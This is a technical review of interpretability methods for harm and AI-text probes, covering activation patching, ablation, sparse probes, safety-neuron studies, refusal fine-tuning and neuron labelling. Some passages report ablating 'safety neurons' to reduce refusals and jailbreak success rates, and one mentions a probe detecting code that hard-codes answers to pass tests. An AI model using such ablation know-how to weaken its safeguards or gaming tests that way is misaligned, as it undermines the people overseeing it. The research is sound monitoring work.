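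In a mixed design, the experimenter edits an early layer during the forward pass and reads a probe on a later one. This matters for detectors such as SIREN, which reads every layer. If the experimenter edits stored activations instead, a change in layer 5 leaves the values from layer 6 unchanged. In a forward pass, those values would change too, and SIREN's score would reflect both changes.

For a linear probe, a probe-only intervention hardly needs an experiment. If $S$ is the set of patched neurons, the score changes by

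$$\Delta s = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(x_i^{\text{source}} - x_i^{\text{target}}).$$

This has the same form as contributions measured from a baseline, with another text as the baseline. Anyone with the weights and activations can calculate the result in advance. It is a legitimate test of an explanation of the score, but calling it "causal" can mislead readers into thinking it reveals something about the language model.

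### AI-text detection in frozen BERT

The most detailed recent example concerns a different kind of flag, one for AI-generated text. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish such text from human writing. For each of six text generators, they took 7,500 texts from the RAID benchmark, half of them written by humans, and recorded BERT's internal state at the marker token that opens each text. That state has 768 coordinates in each of 12 layers, or 9,216 neurons if each coordinate counts as one.

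They trained an L1 probe 15 times per generator, on five splits of the data with each of three random seeds. They standardised the activations first, which avoids the scale problem that affects raw weights. A neuron counted as stable if at least 12 of the 15 probes selected it. Between 45 and 62 neurons met this standard, less than 1% of the total. Any two selections for the same generator had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.67 to 0.76, against less than 0.01 for random sets. The overlap is high partly because the probes shared most of their training texts. Two training sets from the same five-way split have three quarters of their texts in common.

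For the interventions, Blicharz and Grunwald trained a second, dense probe on all 9,216 neurons and kept it fixed. They patched the 53 to 92 neurons that the L1 probe had selected in each run. The flip rate is the share of texts whose classification changed. "Into human" means copying activations from AI-generated texts into human ones, and "into AI" means the reverse. Source and target texts always came from the same domain, such as news or book summaries.

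| Generator | Accuracy of dense probe (%) | Flips, into human (%) | Flips, random neurons (%) | Flips, into AI (%) | Accuracy lost by mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8 | 1.23 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 95.9 | 3.13 | 0.32 | 2.41 | 0.11 |
| MPT | 97.2 | 1.52 | 0.14 | 1.36 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 97.1 | 1.73 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 98.6 | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
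| Cohere | 90.5 | 8.15 | 0.79 | 5.74 | 1.06 |

Patching the selected neurons into human texts flipped the classification of 10 to 16 times as many texts as patching random neurons, but at least 91% of the texts kept their classification for every generator. Blicharz and Grunwald argue that low flip rates are expected because the patch edits fewer than 1% of the 9,216 neurons the probe reads. They therefore regard the ratio to random neurons as the informative figure. They describe the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase", since mean ablation lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 points for every generator except Cohere.

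The ratio is good evidence that the selected neurons matter more to the dense probe than random ones do, but it doesn't show that they account for much of any particular decision. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because both probes were trained on the same texts and would give weight to many of the same neurons. Flip rates also depend on how close the texts already are to the threshold. Cohere, which has the least accurate probe, has by far the most flips.

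The "easy to inject, hard to erase" pattern is also partly due to how the tests work. Half the texts are human and half AI-generated, so the average activation lies midway between the two class averages. Mean ablation therefore moves the score, on average, only half as far as a patch from the other class. Accuracy also hides some of the ablation's effect, because texts that it corrects offset texts that it makes the probe misclassify. And because the probe's score is a sum, patches in the two directions shift it by the same average amount with opposite signs. The difference between their flip rates reflects how the two classes' scores are distributed around the threshold, so it can't separate sufficiency from necessity as it can for logic gates.

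One patch that Blicharz and Grunwald describe in full is more informative than a flip rate. They copied 62 neurons from a Cohere-generated news article into a human-written one, and the probability of AI authorship rose from 0.007 to 0.654. Together, the 62 neurons raised the score by 5.6 points, from about −5.0 to 0.6, which a reader could compare directly with the contribution of the other 9,154. The same set of neurons flipped 47 of 750 human texts in that round of patching.

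Blicharz and Grunwald ran each text through BERT once, stored the activations, and did all the patching and ablation on the stored values, so none of these edits affected BERT's own computation. When they changed a neuron in layer 3, for example, layers 4 to 12 kept their old values. BERT also makes no prediction about AI authorship that a patch could change, since its training involved filling in words, not detecting machine-written text. They generally word their main result accordingly, as a finding about "the probe's AI predictions". To learn whether BERT uses these neurons, they would have had to put the edited values back into the model and measure its word predictions, as Elazar and colleagues did.

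### Redundant neurons

A few dozen selected neurons are enough for most of the detection, even though mean-ablating them causes only small losses when the other 9,000 remain. Blicharz and Grunwald trained a new probe on the stable neurons alone, and it reached 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy. They also kept the original dense probe and replaced the activations of all neurons outside the stable set with their averages. Judging from the differences they report, this left an accuracy of about 82 to 97%. In ERASER's terms, the selected set scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

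Redundancy of this kind hides necessity because many neurons already contribute the same information to the sum. Intervening in the forward pass can trigger a second kind, in which other parts of the model become more active in response. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that normally contribute little to a task but take over when the main ones are disabled. In one earlier study, they compensated for about 70% of the loss. A small effect from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant. Ablating groups of neurons together gives stronger evidence, as does patching in the other direction.

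Flip rates add to the problem because they count only changes that cross a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such all-or-nothing measures when searching for the parts of a model that matter. For example, intervening on any one of ten neurons might lower the harm score by a tenth of the amount needed to remove the flag. Each neuron would then have a flip rate of zero, although the average change in the score would show that all ten have an effect.

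### Activations the model never produces

An edit can also create an effect that does not occur in normal use. If a neuron's activation is 0 on safe texts and 10 on harmful ones, mean ablation might set it to 5, a value that no text produces. That value never occurred in training, so later layers' response to it may reveal little about how they respond to 0 or 10. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt cause such abnormal behaviour and can make the conclusions unreliable.

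Patching makes this less likely because each copied value comes from a real text, but the combined values can still form a pattern that no real text would produce. In the BERT study, a patched set of activations might contain layer 3 values from an AI-generated article and layer 4 values from a human-written one. Such a mix matters little for a linear probe, but it would make the same kind of edit harder to interpret for SIREN's multilayer network.

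### Effects through a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified a less obvious way that patching can mislead when researchers patch along a direction that combines several neurons. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. For an input of $x$, the units have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has a weight of zero. The second could affect the output, but its activation is always zero, so they call it dormant.

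An input of 1 gives activations of $(1, 0, 1)$. If we then patch in an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the patch adds 2 to both and the activations become $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$, the same output that an input of 5 gives, even though the third unit still has its old value. The output changed because the difference in the first unit, which normally has no effect, activated the second unit, which is normally zero.

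Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name a patch removed. Earlier work had found one feed-forward layer unimportant, and patching that entire layer strengthened the preference by 8%. Patching a single direction within the layer, trained to have the desired effect, removed 46.7% of the preference. When they took away the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. They concluded that the direction worked mainly by activating a dormant path, and called the result an interpretability illusion. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in the same test.

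Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They showed that, in the three-unit network, the test would also label the third unit an illusion, even though that unit produces the whole output. Patching its value from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 once the part with no effect on the output is removed. They also noted that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's choice of name in just 4.2% of cases, which they saw as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own.

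Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't be used to define an illusion. But Makelov and colleagues had other evidence. For example, they could find such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. It would be strange to say that a layer represents something because it passes a test that a random layer would also pass.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) address the dispute more generally in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Training a direction to maximize its effect tends to find such parts, so they recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. In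 the GPT-2 case, the effect is 46.7% for the learned direction and −8% for the whole state.

Sparse probes are less prone to this problem because training fits their weights to labels rather than to the effect of a patch, and because experimenters usually copy the selected neurons one by one instead of along a combined direction. In the three-unit network, copying the first two units separately gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1.

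But copying some neurons without others can still upset a balance between them. Suppose a later layer subtracts neuron B from neuron A to cancel out talk about weapons, as the probe in the suppressor example did. If the selected set contains A but not B, a patch from a harmless text about weapons raises A alone, and the later layer responds as if the text were harmful. A random control would not reveal the mistake, since few random neurons would have a comparable effect. Patching the whole layer would reveal it, because A and B would then rise together and cancel.

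## Does the model itself use the neurons the probe selects?

Only edits during the forward pass can show whether a language model itself relies on the neurons a probe selects. The most detailed experiment of this kind on a probe's parts is about truth. Several others are about harm, but nearly all of them measure refusals or harmful output.

### The parts of a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues found that a penalised probe's top features changed with the strength of the penalty. Their main experiments used a truth probe with no penalty. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe is a single direction in layer 20, read at the last token of the prompt. It separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

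To take the probe apart, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. It approximates the activation vector $h$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by that feature's activation $f_i$. The probe's score is then roughly

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

The feature's alignment with the probe is $w^\top d_i$. This corresponds to a neuron's weight, and $f_i \, w^\top d_i$ corresponds to a neuron's contribution.

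Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their alignment, $|w^\top d_i|$, and by their sensitivity, the average of $|\partial M/\partial f_i|$ over the texts. Here $M$ is the model's logit for "True" minus its logit for "False", so sensitivity measures how fast the model's answer shifts when a feature's activation changes slightly. The top 100 features in the two rankings have 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. For lists of 16 to 200 features, the shared fraction stays between 11% and 14%.

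They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's $f_i d_i$ from $h$ and running the rest of the model. The shared set contains features that are high in both rankings. The activation-aware set comes from a mask they trained to reproduce the probe's score from few contributions, so it reflects both how active each feature is and how well it aligns. The figures are averages over five runs.

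| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Shift in the probe's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware set | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Shared set | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from the removal breaking the model.

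The probe direction therefore had a causal effect on the model's answers, although about four fifths of them stayed the same when it was removed. Removing the features most aligned with the direction flipped only a third as many answers as removing the whole direction, so these features were poor guides to what caused the answers. Inactivity can't fully explain their smaller effect, because removing them took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set.

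The activation-aware set flipped nearly as many answers as the whole direction, although only 3 of its 16 features are among the 16 most aligned. This is encouraging for sparse probes, because the mask selects features much as a sparse probe does, by their contributions under a sparsity penalty, and the features it found affected the model's answers as well as the probe's output. The warning applies to lists ranked by weight alone.

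Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that the shared set accounts for much of the probe direction's effect, which is harder to accept. Ablating the shared set shifted the probe's score by only about 5%, yet it flipped two thirds as many answers as deleting the direction entirely. A feature's direction usually aligns only partly with the probe's, and ablating the feature also removes the part that doesn't align. Much of the shared set's effect probably came from removing that part, which does not affect the probe's score.

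It is also unclear whether these features represent truth or just favour the word "True". In a test on 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" 710 times. Removing the 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of the other 90 to "True" (4%). Factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues therefore describe the effect as control over the output and do not claim that it restores honesty. Features that just promoted the word "True" would produce the same pattern, and only a test with different answer words could rule that out.

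Ranking features on half the statements and ablating them on the other half preserved the order of the sets but narrowed the gap. Ablating the shared set flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked high only for the probe. The flip rate rose to 31% with 96 shared features ablated, then fell to 10% with all 126, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

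These results all come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, and from a probe for truth rather than harm. The probe was also dense, and the units were autoencoder features, so the experiment tests the ranking of a probe's parts more than any particular sparse probe.

The method can fail, as it did for a second probe, which reads Qwen3-8B's activations to detect code that passes visible tests by hard-coding the answers. The autoencoder's approximation preserved only 26% of this probe's margin. Removing the most aligned features flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the approximated activations and almost none on the real ones. Anyone who explains a harm probe through autoencoder features should first check how much of the probe's score those features account for.

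### Screening with a probe, then patching

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used probes to screen neurons before running causal tests on refusal. They studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and counted coordinates of both feed-forward layers and attention outputs as neurons. For each model, they trained probes to distinguish harmful requests that it refused from safe ones that it answered.

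They then ran the model on harmful requests and replaced one candidate's activation at a time with its average over safe requests. They measured how much this lowered the probability that the reply would open with a standard refusal phrase. To count as confirmed, a candidate had to cause a clearly larger drop than 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, after a statistical correction for the number of tests.

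| Stage, for text requests | Neurons per model |
|---|---|
| Scanned | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept by the screen | 1,800–2,300 |
| Patched in the first round | 500 |
| Confirmed in the first round | 34–76 |
| Confirmed after three rounds | 48–130 |

Between 85% and 93% of the strongest candidates failed the first causal test. Some of them may still matter, because backup neurons can hide one another's effects. Li and colleagues therefore held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages, trained new probes on the altered model and repeated the search. Over three rounds, they confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 50, 55 and 25 in the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B, where the first round found less than half of the total.

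Ablating all the confirmed neurons together made every model refuse less often, including on a dataset not used in the search. General ability barely changed, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moving by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. So a probe can help find neurons that the model uses, provided a causal test then rules out most of the candidates.

However, the low survival rate doesn't apply directly to probe weights. Li and colleagues ranked neurons by the gap between their two class averages, divided by their standard deviation, and used the probe's weights only for their sign. This ranking avoids suppressors, which have no such gap. Ranking by weight might have done better or worse.

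The choice of training examples also limits what the probe can distinguish. Li and colleagues labelled requests by the model's response because they wanted the probe to detect the model's safety behaviour instead of dangerous subject matter. But they discarded harmful requests that the model answered and safe ones that it refused. In the remaining examples, the model refused every harmful request and answered every safe one, so the probe could not learn to separate harm from refusal.

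Some of the confirmed neurons may affect only the wording of a refusal. Li and colleagues counted refusals both by matching stock phrases such as "I cannot" and by asking GPT-4o to judge whether the reply complied. On the new dataset, ablating the neurons in Gemma-4-31B reduced phrase-matched refusals more than ten times as much as judged refusals, so the model mostly still refused but in different words. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two counts fell by nearly the same amount, which suggests that ablation affected the decision to refuse. "Safety neurons" found by the same procedure could therefore affect the decision to refuse in one model and mainly the wording in another.

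For harmful images paired with a neutral question, the search confirmed between zero and nine neurons per model. Ablating them often reduced refusals substantially on images from the dataset used in the search, but had little consistent effect on new images. Li and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond to visual patterns specific to that dataset. A neuron can therefore pass a causal test and still be a dataset shortcut, because the test only shows that the neuron affects the model's response to the images tested.

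The models may still use images even though no neurons were confirmed. In the four models where Li and colleagues could measure the effect, removing 50 directions affected image-based refusals much more than removing five, whereas for text, removing five produced most of the effect. The image signal is probably spread over too many neurons for single patches to detect.

*CausalDetox* (2026) compares the two ways of choosing more directly, using attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, in Llama-3-8B. Masking the heads that a causal score ranked highest reduced toxic output steadily, by 6.9% with six heads and 16.4% with 36. Masking the heads that a probe ranked highest gave erratic results. Toxicity rose by 3.1% with 12 heads, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, nearly doubled with 36. The probe-ranked heads evidently mattered to the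 model, but much of what they did had little to do with toxicity.

### Selecting neurons by weight and retraining them

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses probe weights to choose which neurons to train. The probe learns to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones using each feed-forward neuron's highest activation over the prompt. The method selects neurons with a positive probe weight more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests by changing only the incoming weights of these neurons, with neurons that respond to similar prompts sharing one update.

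Across ten text models, NeST reduced the share of jailbreak prompts that drew an unsafe reply from 44.5% to 1.1%. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 1.0% but changed billions of parameters, while NeST trained 0.4 million on average. LoRA, a standard method that adds small trainable matrices to a model without selecting neurons, reduced it to 7.6% with ten times as many parameters as NeST.

This makes NeST a good way to strengthen refusals, but it is weak evidence about what the original model used, because training can give a neuron a role it did not have before. Training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers would test whether the selection matters, but Behrouzi and colleagues do not report such a test. The comparison with LoRA is a poor substitute because LoRA and NeST differ in the form of the update as well as in what they train.

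Their other controls vary how many neurons and parameters NeST trains.

| Version of NeST | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|
| Cut-off at 2 standard deviations | 0.5 |
| Cut-off at 3 (default) | 1.1 |
| Cut-off at 4 | 3.7 |
| Default cut-off, one update per layer | 1.5 |
| Default cut-off, one update per neuron | 0.3 |

Keeping only the neurons with the most extreme weights gave the worst result. Behrouzi and colleagues infer that the stricter cut-off discards neurons critical to safety. But it also leaves less to train, and the last two rows of the table show that how freely the model can be trained affects the result even when the neurons stay the same, so the poor result is consistent with either explanation.

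The selection was fairly stable. Sets selected with different random seeds had an average Jaccard overlap of 76.8%, which means that sets of equal size share about 87% of their neurons. The average ranged from 63% for Qwen2.5-7B to 91% for Llama-3.2-1B. Changing the dataset of harmful prompts gave a higher overlap, 90.2%, which Behrouzi and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons respond to harm in general.

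However, the benign prompts stayed the same in that comparison. They all came from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning problems, so a neuron that only distinguishes such problems from ordinary requests could appear in both sets. Replacing the benign prompts as well would have been a harder test.

### Readable in one layer, influential in another

Many layers often carry an easily readable harm signal, but the signal's effect on behaviour can be concentrated in far fewer. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) computed a separate harm direction for each layer of two models and removed one direction at a time during the forward pass. They tested this on 200 jailbreaks that the models would normally refuse. Removing the direction at the layer where the harm signal rose fastest reduced refusals by about a third. Removing it at an early or late layer reduced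 them by only a few percentage points.

How well each layer reveals harm doesn't explain this difference. Mohammad and Bayazıt also built detectors from parts of Llama-3.1-8B. The detector built from the late third of the layers had an F1 of 84.9 and the one from the middle third had 84.2, although the most influential layer was in the middle. If a probe relies on late layers, a moderator can tell where the detector found its evidence, but can't infer that those layers determined the refusal.

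The experiment has no random direction for comparison at the influential layer, so part of the drop could reflect that layer's sensitivity to any edit. The small effects at other layers are also ambiguous, because Mohammad and Bayazıt computed their directions with linear discriminant analysis, whose weights can differ greatly from the pattern of the harm signal. Removing such a direction prevents one probe from detecting the signal but may leave much of it for later layers to use.

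*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with another intervention, which replaced the part of the activations typical of harmful prompts with the corresponding average for benign ones. This affected refusals less at the layers where harmful and benign prompts were easiest to separate.

*SafeDepth* (2026) used a probe at layer 16 that recognised harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Skipping a single later layer turned six refusals into harmful replies, while 170 others remained refusals. Because the skipped layer came after layer 16, the probe's score for a given prompt was the same whether the model refused or complied. The probe was right about the prompt in both cases, but its score could not explain why the model's behaviour changed.

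The clearest example of information that a model contains but doesn't use comes from a small vision model. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained the model to count squares and rectangles in simple images. It divides each image into a grid of patches, gives each patch its own token, and takes its answer from an additional summary token. They trained probes to read the count from individual tokens and patched the activations of the same tokens between pairs of images.

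In one pair of images, the first contains a square and a rectangle and the second contains only the square. Copying the activations of the square's token from the first image into the second in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the square is the same in both images. Yet probes predicted the count poorly from such tokens in those layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the tokens' activations no longer changed the answer.

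The summary token showed the opposite order from the object tokens. Probes could read the count from it by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the objects into the summary token, which would overwrite an early patch. By the end, the object tokens still contain the count, but the model no longer uses them. The evidence covers one model and 20 pairs of synthetic images, and Huang and Chang call their explanation preliminary.

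A probe may detect harm from last-layer outputs that cannot affect the model's reply. The next token depends on the last layer's output only at the final position, and no later layer reads the outputs at earlier positions. SIREN averages over every position in each layer, so for any neuron it selects in the last layer, almost all the values in the average come from positions where that neuron can no longer influence what the model says.

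A probe's accuracy may be useless for finding the influential layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on the full hidden state of Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model, performed at its ceiling in every layer, whereas interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to one direction narrowed the search to the first 16 layers but did not single out layer 5.

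### The model's stated verdict

Very little work tests a model's stated harm verdicts rather than its refusals. In the closest recent example, *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) asked three vision-language models to classify image-question pairs as safe or unsafe.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built 117 matched pairs in which the image and the question are harmless separately but may be dangerous together. In one pair, the image shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and the question changes from "Can I stand behind the railing?", which is safe, to "Can I stand beyond the railing?", which is unsafe. Other pairs keep the question and change the image, for example by changing the colour of a traffic light. Two annotators had to agree on every label. For pairs that a model classified correctly, they copied activations from one version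 to the other and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards its verdict on the version the activations came from.

Patching the changed word or image region moved the verdict in earlier layers, while patching the final token moved it in later layers. Adding a direction to the final token's activations also moved the verdict. This direction was the average difference between the safe and unsafe versions of the other pairs. Since it came from different examples, it must capture something the verdicts have in common. That could be the answer word itself, because "Yes" always meant safe and "No" always meant unsafe.

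They also trained a linear readout on the final token's activations. It predicted the model's own verdicts, including the mistaken ones, more accurately than it predicted the correct labels. Developers usually train harm probes on human labels. When the model and the annotators disagree, a probe that matches the annotators does not reflect the model's judgment, even if it detects harm well.

The patches replaced the whole activation vector at a token, so they don't show which neurons within it mattered. Earlier steering experiments on harmfulness also changed models' answers to a question about harm, but they used directions spread over many neurons. No published study appears to have edited a sparse harm probe's selected neurons during the forward pass and measured the effect on the model's stated verdict.

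An experimenter could test whether the model uses SIREN's 571 selected neurons by patching them in Llama-3.2-1B between matched harmful and harmless requests, then asking the model whether the request could cause harm. The question would need to be worded so that "Yes" means harmful in half the trials and "No" means harmful in the rest, to separate the verdict from the word. As a control, the experimenter would patch the same number of random neurons with changes of similar size. If the verdict changed with the patch much more often than in the control, the name "safety neurons" would have some support. If only SIREN's score changed, the neurons would still help to explain the flag, but not the model's own verdict.

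## Can anyone say what a selected neuron means?

Even if SIREN's 571 selected neurons passed every causal test, a reviewer could not use them to explain a flag without labels for what each neuron represents. Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron of this kind polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons arise when a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a layer responds to many more concepts than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one.

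Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, and has to represent three kinds of text.

| Text | Activation of A | Activation of B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sports report | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A probe with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5 flags the threat and passes the other two texts. Other weights would pick out the sports report or the recipe, so two neurons are enough for three concepts as long as each text contains only one of them. But a threat to poison somebody's soup might contain both the threat and recipe concepts. If their activations add up, A and B are both 1, as they are for a sports report, and the probe passes the message. Superposition causes this kind of interference, which stays low when the concepts rarely occur together.

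Neuron A has a positive weight in a threat probe, but it is just as active on sports reports as on threats, so calling it a "threat neuron" would be misleading. The probe passes sports reports only because neuron B cancels A's contribution. If the training texts were all threats and recipes, a probe limited to one neuron could keep only A and classify every training text correctly, but it would then flag sports reports.

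### Coordinates of the residual stream

Feed-forward neurons may have meanings of their own because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Suppose the function is $\max(0, x)$ and two neurons have inputs of 1 and −1. The outputs are 1 and 0. If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the inputs become 1.41 and 0. The function changes neither number, and turning the axes back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The result therefore depends on the choice of axes, which may lead the model to learn concepts that line up with individual neurons.

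Nothing similar happens to the residual stream, which the layers read from and write to through matrices. If an engineer rotated its axes and adjusted every matrix to match, the model would give the same answers, apart from some details of how it rescales the vectors. But a concept that occupied one coordinate might then be spread over hundreds, and a sparse probe would select different coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues allow that quirks of the training algorithm may still make some coordinates special. Even so, SIREN's neurons, which are probably residual-stream coordinates, are poor candidates for labels.

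Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found a practical sign of this in OpenAI's GPT-4o. A probe was less accurate when it used each residual-stream coordinate's highest activation over a text than when it used the activations at the last token. With SAE features, using the highest activations made the probe much more accurate. The highest value of a coordinate or feature is useful to a probe only if a high value means something.

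### Early and middle layers

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found both polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and apparently single-purpose ones in the Pythia models. They searched the early layers for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word when it appears in other pairs. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of them separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because few other phrases activated all three. A sparse probe can thus detect a concept very well with neurons that are not specific to it.

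The middle layers looked more promising. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in programs written in Go. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues thought these neurons were single-purpose but said this is extremely difficult to prove. Proving it would require defining what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions. They already knew of some, since the French neuron also responds to French names in text in other languages.

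Harm is more like these contexts than like a two-word phrase, which gives some hope of finding readable harm neurons in the middle layers. But harm is also a very broad category. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe may need several neurons because of superposition, or because the concept is made up of narrower ones, such as "athlete" from one neuron per sport. In the second case, each neuron could have a clear label, but it would be narrower than "harm".

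### How a neuron gets a label

The simplest way to label a neuron is to run the model on a large collection of texts, read the 20 that activate the neuron most, and name what they have in common. For one early neuron in the smallest Pythia model, 16 of the top 20 examples in ten billion tokens contain German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone reading only those examples would label the neuron after the German words and miss that it also responds to "prime factors".

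Gurnee and colleagues were similarly surprised by neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. When they averaged the activations for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons responded to anything about the sport, while the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

Reading examples by hand is slow, so Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated it in 2023 for the feed-forward neurons of GPT-2. One language model reads texts marked with the neuron's activations and writes a description. Another model receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to safety.

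A half-right description can score well. Suppose a neuron responds to an insult and to a football term, and its activations on four words are 0, 8 (the insult), 0 and 6 (the football term). The second model predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0 from the description "insults". The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.73, although the description omits the football term.

### Testing the label

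Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, set a stricter standard. A neuron that represents a concept should activate on all texts that refer to the concept and only on those. This requires both precision (the share of activating texts that fit the label) and recall (the share of fitting texts that activate the neuron). They also tested whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. They applied both tests to descriptions that GPT-4 had written of GPT-2 XL neurons in Bills and colleagues' project. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

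According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or responds to something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French.

Precision also depends on the mix of texts in the test. Suppose a neuron is active on 95% of threats and 5% of other messages. In a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is 95%. If only one message in a thousand is a threat, its precision is about 2%, so nearly all the messages that activate it are not threats. Gurnee and colleagues found this problem in a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 on their test set, but in the raw counts, paper titles made up less than half of what activated it, and section titles made up the rest.

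A probe can even select a neuron for a concept that is missing from the texts that activate the neuron most. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used sparse probing to find feed-forward neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases, with a mean AUC of 0.988. Yet the text that activated a selected neuron most almost never contained the phrase. Someone who labelled these neurons from their most activating texts would describe something unrelated to the phrases the probe selected them for.

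Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how easily the texts that activate one neuron can be told apart from those that activate another. For the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as learned features similar to those of an SAE, but they did noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations. A flagged message may well activate a selected neuron only moderately, and a label based on the texts that activate it most is then a poor guide.

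### Sparse autoencoder features

An SAE tries to undo superposition by giving each concept a number of its own. It is a small network trained on the activations of a frozen language model, without any labels. If $h$ is the activation vector, the SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the feature activations, and there are many more of them than neurons. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while holding most of $z$ at zero, either by penalizing the total activation or by keeping only the $k$ largest entries. Weng and colleagues turn 2,048 numbers into 20,480 features and, in their preferred version, let 200 be active at once.

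In the example with A and B, an SAE could learn three features, one for each kind of text. It could reconstruct a sports report from the sports feature alone or from the threat and recipe features together. If every feature's direction has length 1, the sports feature needs an activation of 1.41, while the other two need 1 each, for a total of 2. The penalty favors the smaller total, so the SAE would use the sports feature alone, and a probe could give the threat feature a weight without having to cancel anything. But an SAE cannot recover a distinction that the layer's activations have lost. The threat to poison the soup has the same activations as a sports report, so the SAE would represent it as a sports report.

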